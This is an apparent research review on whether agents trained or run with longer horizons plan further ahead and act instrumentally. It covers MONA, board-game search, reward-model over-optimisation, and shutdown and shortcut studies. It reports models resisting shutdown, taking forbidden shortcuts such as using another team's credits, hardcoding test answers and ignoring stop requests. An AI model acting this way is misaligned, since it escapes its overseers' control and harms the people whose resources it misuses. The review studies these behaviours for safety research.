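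Adding approval to the reward while keeping a long horizon could make matters worse. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an example in which slightly confusing means with ends in the reward function leads an agent that optimises it to perform very badly on the true reward. Suppose an overseer gives 5 points of approval whenever the agent picks up the tool. A long-horizon agent trained on the total would repeatedly put the tool down and pick it up again, because this earns 5 points every two steps, compared with 4 for working with the tool. A one-step agent holding the tool would keep working, because putting it down earns nothing at that step.

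MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that fits within one step. In the programming task, for example, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, although a penalty for long code meant this brought no net gain in reward. Designers must therefore choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but a very capable agent might still do serious damage in a step that looks small.

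Shortening the horizon does not guarantee safer behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the path worth 91 points, while a two-step agent chooses a different path for its better second step and ends with −91. Similarly, an agent may take the first part of a harmful plan for unrelated reasons and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

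### Goals that reach beyond the training episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that even a reliable limit on what training rewards would not necessarily limit the trained system's goals. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of getting coins within those ten minutes, or of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals earn the same reward, so training does not directly favor the first.

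Carlsmith suggests that goals may lack time limits by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still care afterwards whether the problem is solved. However, training never directly rewards caring about what happens after the episode, and penalises it whenever it reduces reward within the episode. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to wait. Carlsmith thinks this works best before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals might take the coins now to protect those goals.

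A short training horizon also does not guarantee that a model will be unable to carry out long plans. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that policies trained only to reach nearby goals can, under certain conditions, succeed at distant ones, and finds that some algorithms produce such policies in practice. This result concerns competence rather than motivation.

Far-sighted approval could also lead a system to develop long-term goals. Carlsmith considers a method close to MONA, in which a company wants an AI system to maximise the company's long-term profit but can't wait years to reward it, so it rewards actions that seem likely to increase profit later. The system may learn only to please its evaluators, but if the method works as the company hopes, the system will care about results well beyond the training episode. Because the evaluators only predict those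 results, they may not be able to tell a system that wants honest profit from one that ignores the harm it does to others.

A training method's stated horizon can also be misleading. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and leaving 10 points for the next day's agent. An algorithm that counts only the current day's reward should learn to take the point, and simple policy-gradient training did. But with some settings, Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, learned to leave the points almost 90 per cent of the time, even though it was set to ignore future reward. Developers therefore need to test what a training method encourages.

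Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent could have goals that differ from its reward and could use a single action to commit its future self to those goals. MONA training gives the agent no incentive to do this but doesn't rule it out. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, expects a different problem by default. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said developers might train AI systems on tasks lasting "a week or a month at most", and predicted that such systems would learn to seek a high score over that period.

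Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, suggests that developers could use MONA to produce agents that care only about the return on their current action. Such an agent would find it nearly impossible to seize power, because it would have to do so in one action. The essay expresses little confidence that such agents would fail to collude across many actions.

Carlsmith proposes training models on episodes of different lengths and measuring how far ahead their goals extend. The MONA experiments varied the training horizon but could not measure this. The gridworld agents learned one small task, and the language model's episodes ended after two steps, so neither had a chance to give up reward within an episode for something after it.

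## Language models that look ahead in board games

A language model trained with MONA's one-step horizon can still write out a long plan before it acts. Reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer, do this routinely. In a board game, they often write out a possible move, the opponent's reply and the next move, much like a branch of a chess program's search tree. But a chess program chooses its move from the tree by a fixed rule, while a language model can play a move that its written analysis doesn't support, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily deeper planning.

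### Turning written reasoning into search trees

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other to find out how far ahead the models plan in their written reasoning. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is rarer online than chess, so the models are less likely to play it from memory, and psychologists had already studied how people plan in it. Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The analysis covers 9,696 complete reasoning traces from 14 of the models, because only summaries of the reasoning were available for the other 13.

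GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. For example, if a trace contains one candidate move with two possible replies by the opponent, then a second candidate move with no replies, its tree has a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2 plies. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves named in the text. As a check, a person converted 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's for 98.6 per cent of these traces and was identical for 75 per cent. Most of the mismatches were small.

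Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The same network wrote larger trees and won more often when it played at the higher of two levels of reasoning effort.

The trees were shallow, however. The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies across the models, and it ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people search 4 to 6 plies deep in the same game, with experts searching deepest. This comparison is rough because the psychologists inferred people's search depth from their moves, while Chen and colleagues measured it from what the models wrote down.

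Chen and colleagues then predicted each model's win rate from breadth and depth together. Breadth was a clear predictor (p = 0.0025), but depth was not (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that looking further ahead did not help, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together. Their analysis of individual moves is more informative.

### Which part of the tree predicts the move

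Chen and colleagues compared several rules for getting from a tree to a move. All of them use the same evaluation, h(s), which scores a position by counting features such as two or three pieces in an open line and pieces near the centre. The rules differ in how they combine these scores:

- The full-tree rule scores only the leaves and passes the values up by minimax, as a chess program does.
- The myopic rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything below it.
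- The discount rule mixes the two. A leaf is worth h(s), and any other position is worth

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(best next position)

The best next position is the one with the highest value on the language model's turn and the lowest value on its opponent's turn. The parameter γ measures how much the deeper part of the tree affects the choice, and is not the discount factor of the model's objective. The selection rule is the full-tree rule at γ = 1 and the myopic rule at γ = 0.

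Suppose move A scores 0.6 immediately but only 0.1 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 0.4 immediately and 0.3 after the reply. The myopic rule selects A and the full-tree rule selects B. Under the discount rule, A is worth 0.6 − 0.5γ and B is worth 0.4 − 0.1γ, so the selected move changes from A to B as γ rises past 0.5.

The myopic rule fitted the actual moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough usable trees. Only the myopic rule correctly predicted the model's move on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns for only the full-tree rule. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier studies of people playing the same game, tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

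An evaluation that scored deep positions inaccurately could also produce this result, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general evaluation that counts every possible mix of pieces in a line of four. The myopic rule again fitted better for every model. The best γ was exactly zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so deeper moves may have had some influence on them.

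These "myopic" models can still detect some future dangers without any search. For example, h(s) registers the threat when the opponent has three in an open line and will win on the next ply. Models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more games. As in chess, a good evaluation can replace a ply or two of lookahead. It can also favour preparatory moves, such as taking squares near the centre, without the model calculating how they will help.

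### Removing parts of the reasoning

A rule that predicts a model's moves may not describe how the model chooses them. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the reasoning of three models and had each choose again without reasoning further. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision. In most versions they also removed the analysis of one candidate move, then restored parts of it. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

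| Analysis removed, besides the final decision | Analysis of the chosen move | Longest analysis of another move |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs that name only the candidate move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

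Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of turns. The written analysis of the chosen move clearly matters, but nearly all of its effect comes from the paragraphs about the move itself, and restoring the opponent's replies as well made little difference.

This experiment shows which text the model's final answer depends on, but it is less informative about how the model came to write that text. A paragraph saying that a move "looks strong" may name no other move but still summarize several plies of analysis. The researchers would have restored such a paragraph, and with it the conclusion of the deeper search. A stricter test would remove the deep analysis as soon as the model wrote it, then let the model continue.

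The models also repeated their original move in 40 to 68 per cent of turns after the whole analysis of it was removed from the trace. In those turns, other parts of the trace, or computation that never appeared in the text, must have been enough to produce the move. Models seem to be doing more of this hidden computation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Chen and colleagues studied one game and mostly open models from 2025, so newer models may look further ahead than their results suggest, and may not write it down.

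Training also affects whether a model acts on what it writes. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained language models to play chess. Models trained to predict the best move, and then with reinforcement learning, played best, but their reasoning was often inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves.

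A written plan is therefore poor evidence of why a model takes a detour. The model may describe how a preparatory move will help five moves later but choose it because it rates the next position highly. It may also describe the benefit correctly and then not play the move.

### Attractive first steps

If a model chooses each step by how good that step looks, it should do badly on tasks where the best first step looks unpromising. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database, for example from a film to its director and on to the director's birthplace. The language model and the scores stayed the same, and only the method of choosing links changed:

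- Single-step choice follows the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps several partial paths and drops those with the lowest scores so far.
- Lookahead follows each option some way forward and judges it by the results.

As the questions required more links, the accuracy of single-step choice fell quickly. Beam search did only a little better, and lookahead's accuracy fell much more slowly. Wang and colleagues also identified "myopic traps", links that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. Single-step choice and beam search often took these on the first step, and lookahead took far fewer. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all three methods did equally well, so most of the difference came from that step.

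The tool example from the first section shows why keeping more paths may not help. Work earns 1 unit per step, and the trip to the tool takes three steps that earn nothing. Suppose a beam search keeps the two best partial plans. After two steps, the four plans have earned 2, 1, 1 and 0 units. The plan that goes straight towards the tool has earned 0, so the search drops it one step before it reaches the tool. Starting the trip later doesn't help, because a plan that has just spent two steps travelling always ranks below two plans that have worked more.

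Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed beam width, there is an environment in which beam search discards the best plan at the first step. This is a worst-case result, and it depends on scores that can be misleading about the future. They also describe reasoning as step-by-step greedy choice, which fits some models better than others, since a model that writes out several steps and acts on them is already looking ahead.

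The paper's method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to explore possible futures, takes one step and then searches again. With FLARE, Llama 8B often did better than the much larger GPT-4o did with step-by-step reasoning. These experiments come close to measuring detours, because the agent has to pass over an attractive step for a better result later. They did not test whether the agent was securing anything generally useful, such as resources or open options.

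### Language models inside a search

FLARE belongs to a line of work that uses a language model as part of an explicit search. A well-known early example, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), describes a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on text records of chess and other games. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can also predict the position after a move. It learned its chess estimates from Stockfish's evaluations but does not use Stockfish when it plays.

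In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and calls the language model to score positions and predict the results of moves. The chess ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent.

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
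| 2,000 | 3209 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points. The ratings are approximate because the program was too slow to play at the speed for which the reference ratings were set, but they clearly rise with more simulations. Here the extra computation affects the move by design, since MCTS chooses moves based on the results of its simulations.

In internal search, the language model writes the tree itself. Schultz and colleagues trained a model on minimax trees written out as text, with positions scored by Stockfish. The model then produced a tree and a final move in one answer, and it played better when prompted for a wider or deeper tree. The largest trees tested had four moves at each position and were two plies deep. Chen and colleagues' models also wrote trees, but they were not trained on examples in which the final move followed from the tree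 by minimax. Schultz and colleagues did not remove parts of the text to check how much the final move depended on it.

The model also showed the indifference seen in Go programs. In winning positions, it could rate several moves as certain to win and then move its pieces aimlessly. Such moves don't form a sound plan, but they also don't mean the model has misjudged who is winning. The researchers fixed the aimless play in the basic model by also training it to name the move Stockfish would choose. For internal search, they instead stopped games once one side had a decisive lead.

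Later systems have extended both kinds of search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro write a Python simulator for a game from its rules and a few sample games. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then used the simulator to plan, running 1,000 simulations per move. In nine of ten games, this combination did as well as or better than Gemini choosing moves directly.

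Some of these wins were forfeits, which don't show the value of planning. The search program won all 200 backgammon games only because Gemini forfeited every one by failing to give a legal move in time. In an invented variant of chess, 189 of its 200 wins were forfeits. Connect Four is better evidence, since the program won all 200 games and only three were forfeits. In a new version of tic-tac-toe, it won 182 of 200 games with no forfeits.

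*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) found a similar advantage in Connect Four, where search won 29 games and lost 1 against the same language model playing directly. The paper also showed that a simulator can pass its tests and still make search less effective. The usual test compares the simulator with the real game on randomly played games. In a small war game, Aguilar Martín added a rule that decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of well-played ones. A simulator without this rule could pass the test perfectly, yet an agent planning with it scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when the simulators were equal.

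If *c* is the cost of the missing rule in play, *p* is the chance that a random game reveals it and *N* is the number of test games, the expected harm is

c · (1 − p)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.025, the test misses the rule 60 per cent of the time with 20 games and 8 per cent with 100. Showing the language model more examples did not fix the simulator, because the model encoded the rules it was given and did not infer the missing one. Testing positions reached in skilled play is more effective, which matters for detours because a long plan may depend on late, unusual positions that random tests seldom reach.

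Internal search has developed mainly through training. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained MuZero-like programs on board games and turned records of their searches into written explanations. Each explanation compares the chosen move with an alternative and, where possible, includes a reply by the opponent. A small language model trained on these explanations won 45 per cent of games of types it had not trained on, up from 15 per cent, without running a separate search during play. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. These gains don't establish that the model searches internally, since it may also have learned to judge positions better.

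### When more search finds the scorer's mistakes

Board games have exact final results, but in most other tasks a search has to rely on a learned scorer, often called a reward model or verifier, to choose the best answer or plan. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N separate answers and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Raising N adds options without making the search deeper.

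The section on random scores showed that the best-scoring option tends to be overrated. If the true values and the errors are independent and both normally distributed, this does limited damage. The chosen answer's true quality still rises with N, though more slowly than its score. Quality falls when rare bad answers receive exceptionally high scores. Suppose 1 answer in 200 is wrong but gets a higher score than any correct answer. Half of the other answers are correct, and the scorer always ranks those above the remaining wrong ones. The chance of returning a correct answer is then

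0.995ᴺ · (1 − 0.5ᴺ)

This rises from 50 per cent for one sample to 95 per cent for ten, then falls to 61 per cent for 100 and 8 per cent for 512. A few samples are enough to find a correct answer, and further sampling mostly increases the chance of finding a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this rise and fall with a small Llama model and a learned reward model. They compared three ways of choosing among N answers, for N up to 512. The first used the reward model's score, the second used only a penalty for answers unlike those the language model typically writes, and the third combined the two. They penalized such answers because a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text. The table gives each method's highest accuracy at any N, followed by its accuracy at N = 512.

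| Test | Reward model | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On the last two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so this reward model was poorly suited to them. The large fall on BigBench-Hard shows how badly selection can go wrong with an unsuitable scorer, but a better scorer might produce a much smaller fall. Besides a rise followed by a fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: true quality can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall at first and then recover.

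Step-by-step search gives the scorer more influence, because its scores also determine which partial answers the search continues. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), this kind of search did better than repeated sampling at small sample sizes and worse at large ones, where it was still improving, but more slowly than repeated sampling.

Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that when a search keeps only the highest-scoring partial answer, one overrated dead end at any step can displace every partial answer that could still succeed, and no later step can undo the mistake. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of this error, the search is still on a workable path in 82 per cent of cases after 10 steps and 45 per cent after 40. They cite earlier experiments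 in which step-by-step search fell further behind best-of-N as its depth increased. Their remedy is to keep several high-scoring partial answers that differ from one another, so a single scoring error is less likely to affect them all. This improved results by 17 to 35 per cent on average.

In most such experiments, nobody knows exactly how the scorer is wrong. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the errors themselves in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. A simulated robot sampled up to 75 short action sequences, and a verifier predicted the results of each over five control steps and scored them for progress and safety. One of the errors made the verifier's simulated arm respond too strongly to commands, while the environment in which the robot acted stayed the same.

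In one group of human-safety tasks, raising N from 30 to 75 reduced safe completions from 82 to 70 per cent and increased safety violations from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only 50 attempts. Over all 60 task settings, more sampling still helped slightly. As N rose from 1 to 75, safe completions increased from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent with the faulty verifiers and to 49.8 per cent with an accurate one. Violations fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5 per cent with the accurate one.

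To see where the harm came from, the researchers also analysed individual decisions, in one case allowing only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe actions selected still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Larger samples contained more unsafe actions that the verifier missed, and some of these scored highest for progress. Choosing among candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, reduced the harm in some settings. With the over-responsive arm, it raised safe completions from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent.

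These experiments counted correct answers, completed tasks and safety violations, not instrumental subgoals. But the same mechanism could produce useless detours. Suppose 5 per cent of the plans an agent samples include a trip to fetch a tool, and the scorer overrates the tool enough to rank those plans first. The agent fetches the tool 5 per cent of the time with one sample, 40 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with 75. Its objective and search depth stay the same, and the extra samples only make it more likely to find a plan with an inflated score. If the scorer overrates immediate progress instead, more sampling will remove useful detours. Khattar and colleagues' design could test both predictions by counting trips to the tool as the number of samples increases, once with an accurate scorer and once with a faulty one.

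## Language-model agents that reason longer or work on longer tasks

The board-game studies in the previous section measured how far ahead language models look, but not whether they try to gain resources, stay switched on or get round the limits people set for them. Other studies record this kind of behaviour, and each varies something that could loosely count as a horizon, such as how long a model reasons, how long its developers trained it or how far it has got with a task. None of them changes planning depth while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show whether deeper planning makes instrumental behaviour more common.

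### Longer reasoning and being switched off

Of these quantities, reasoning length is the closest to search depth. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied it by giving models a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) for their reasoning, from none up to 16,384 for Claude Sonnet 4. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort levels of low, medium and high. Models with larger budgets wrote more, though the link was modest.

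One set of questions, called Survival Instinct, asks a model whether it accepts being switched off. In one example, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model must say whether it is okay with this. The table shows how often three models accepted being switched off.

| Model | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
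| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 71% | about 72% |

Only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline on this set of safety questions. Gema and colleagues ran 15 sets and focused on this one because its trends were clearest, so chance may account for part of the result. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy trends. On questions about accepting correction, several models gave fewer safe answers with reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

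Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about planning. A planning agent resists shutdown because it can't reach its goal once switched off. Here the model has no task to finish, and its answer doesn't affect whether anyone switches it off.

Sonnet 4's explanations don't look like instrumental reasoning either. Without reasoning, it tended to write that it had no sense of self-preservation. With the largest reasoning budget, it often described feelings, such as "I sense a deep reluctance", and often questioned whether they were real. In one long answer, it wrote that a better assistant would be the better outcome overall, but still objected to being unplugged. A model whose only reason to keep running was to help people would have accepted being unplugged, since the better assistant would help them more.

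Reasoning for longer can make a model less accurate. In another of the tests, Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added a riddle about the probability that these were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 answered such questions almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90 per cent as it reasoned longer and tried to use the irrelevant numbers. On logic puzzles, models often second-guessed sound deductions in their longest answers. The four-in-a-row players also wrote shallow search trees, so a long text may contain little lookahead.

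The effort settings that companies offer have a similar problem. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that raising the setting changes how agents solve tasks, not just how long they deliberate. Even when agents solved more tasks overall at a higher setting, they often failed some that they had solved at a lower one. If an agent overstepped its instructions more often at high effort, the reason might be that it planned further ahead or that it switched to a different method.

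### Blocking the permitted route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) recorded what agents did rather than what they said they wanted. They gave ten models seven short computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, which in most versions broke a rule. In some tasks the shortcut used someone else's resources, and in others it interfered with controls that would pause or end the work. A program checked the computer's final state to see whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had used the shortcut.

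Each model attempted every task three times in each of eight versions. Agents used the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The counts for each version can be calculated from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Standard, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
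| Standard, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Standard, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Standard, with critical and existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents took a permitted shortcut much more often when it was useful, which is good evidence that they took it as a means to an end. Blocking the official route increased shortcut use the most, by 15.7 percentage points.

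Higher stakes made no comparable difference, but this doesn't mean that the agents ignored them. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability s₁ by the official route and s₂ by the shortcut, values success at V and counts breaking the rule as a cost of c. It gains from the shortcut only if

(s₂ − s₁) · V > c

When the official route was open, agents completed about 99 per cent of tasks, so the shortcut could raise their chance of success by only about 0.01. With V = 10 and c = 1, the benefit of the shortcut would be 0.1, which is less than c. Doubling the stakes to V = 20 raises the benefit to only 0.2. If the official route is blocked and the shortcut always works, the benefit is 10 even at the original stakes. A careful planner would therefore also have responded to the blocked route and not to the stakes. To test whether agents respond to stakes, researchers would need to raise them while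 the official route is blocked.

When the official route was blocked, most agents did not take the shortcuts they found, and they completed only 12 per cent of these tasks. An agent that cared only about finishing would have taken the shortcuts. In one case, an agent running GLM-5.1 covered a budget shortfall with another team's credits, while one running GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

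Many of these shortcuts lead directly to the goal. Taking another team's credits, for example, solves the problem at once, so an agent needs to look only a step or two ahead to see the benefit.

The order of events also suggests that the agents were reacting to obstacles. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that 83 involved a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. An agent that plans a few steps, meets an obstacle and plans again can behave this way without having intended to break a rule at the start. The researchers found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users' intentions.

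The behaviour was concentrated in a few models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the obstacle, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect. The first change gave the agents another acceptable way to end the task, and the second made the rule clearer. Neither required them to plan less deeply.

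### One model at sixteen stages of training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, examined how training affects what a model writes about such choices. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

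At each stage, the model responded to the same 76 scenarios about topics such as avoiding shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or appearing to cooperate. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.5 or above counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the same responses.

| Stage of training | Instrumental according to GPT-4o | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|
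| After example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is uncertain, because it is the highest of many measurements and the result of a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The rates at the neighbouring stages were 34.2 and 38.2 per cent.

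The fall from the first stage to the final model is better supported, although the paper reports different p-values for it in the abstract (0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test) and the body (0.009 and 0.02). The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Between the two stages, 13 scenarios went from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

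The judges are a bigger problem. They agreed on 68.75 per cent of responses on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. But the two percentages in each row of the table add up to 100 or slightly more, as one would expect if the second judge classified almost nothing as instrumental. The judges would then agree almost only on the responses that GPT-4o also classified as non-instrumental. For the first stage and the final model, the average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if the second judge had given every response a zero. The second judge therefore provides almost no independent support for the rise and fall that GPT-4o found.

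The model also had to respond within 1,024 tokens. If later training made its reasoning longer, this limit would have cut off more responses before the model wrote what it would do. That alone could have lowered the rate.

Alparslan and colleagues think that rewarding correct maths and code may give a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, and may narrow what it writes. That is plausible, but they didn't compare different rewards. They varied the amount and type of training but, unlike the MONA experiments, did not vary how far ahead training gave credit for later rewards. A larger model from the same family also had a lower rate after its last training stage than after its first (22.4 against 35.5 per cent), but they did not test the stages in between.

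### Asking an agent to stop partway through a task

An agent that values finishing its task has a reason to resist when someone tells it to stop, and the strength of that reason may depend on how close it is to finishing. Suppose finishing is worth 1 and the agent discounts that value by a factor of γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 0.005 from 50 steps away and 0.59 from 5 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.61 and 0.95. An agent with the lower γ should therefore resist mainly near the end, while one with the higher γ should resist at almost any point. A planner with a short search depth and leaves valued at zero would also resist only near the end, because its search would not reach the completed task until then.

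Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, collected the data needed to look for such a pattern, although this was not their main aim. They inserted a request to stop at ten different points in records of agents working on programming tasks, and recorded how seven models responded. The agents could verify the request by checking a digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

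Non-compliance followed a different pattern in each of the three sets. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software, it rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, and more of the later responses said that the task was nearly finished. This pattern is consistent with a short-sighted agent. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, non-compliance peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. On the developer sessions, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent throughout.

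On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B's suspicion of requests changed during the task, along with its closeness to the goal. It failed to comply with 21.6 per cent of the earliest requests but only 2.9 per cent of the latest, largely because it called fewer of the later ones suspicious. An agent that thinks a request is a trick may ignore it without wanting to keep running. Also, a request's position in the record measures how many messages came before it, not how much work remains.

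The agents' explanations give some support for an instrumental motive. In 12 to 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set, the agent put the task ahead of the request. Some models treated a warning about their token budget as a reason to hurry, even though it included an instruction to stop at once. One wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But on SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

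How the request arrives matters far more than its position. In separate runs where the request had no signature or named operator, Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 0 to 23.0 per cent. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of that study's results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the resistance in such experiments to ambiguous instructions.

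How often a model behaves instrumentally also depends on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 16.7 per cent of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, but ignored at most 1.1 per cent of requests to stop when it could check the signature.

Biyani and colleagues requested medium reasoning effort on the two benchmarks and did not set it for the developer sessions, so we can't tell from their results what happens when agents reason longer. They also tested only how agents respond to a request, so, as they point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant. Deeper planning would probably matter more for preventing a request than for responding to one, because the agent would have to foresee the request and act beforehand.

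### Long tasks and METR's time horizon

The best-known "horizon" measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

To calculate it, METR does the following:

1. It pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
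2. It runs the AI agent on each task several times.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR estimates a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

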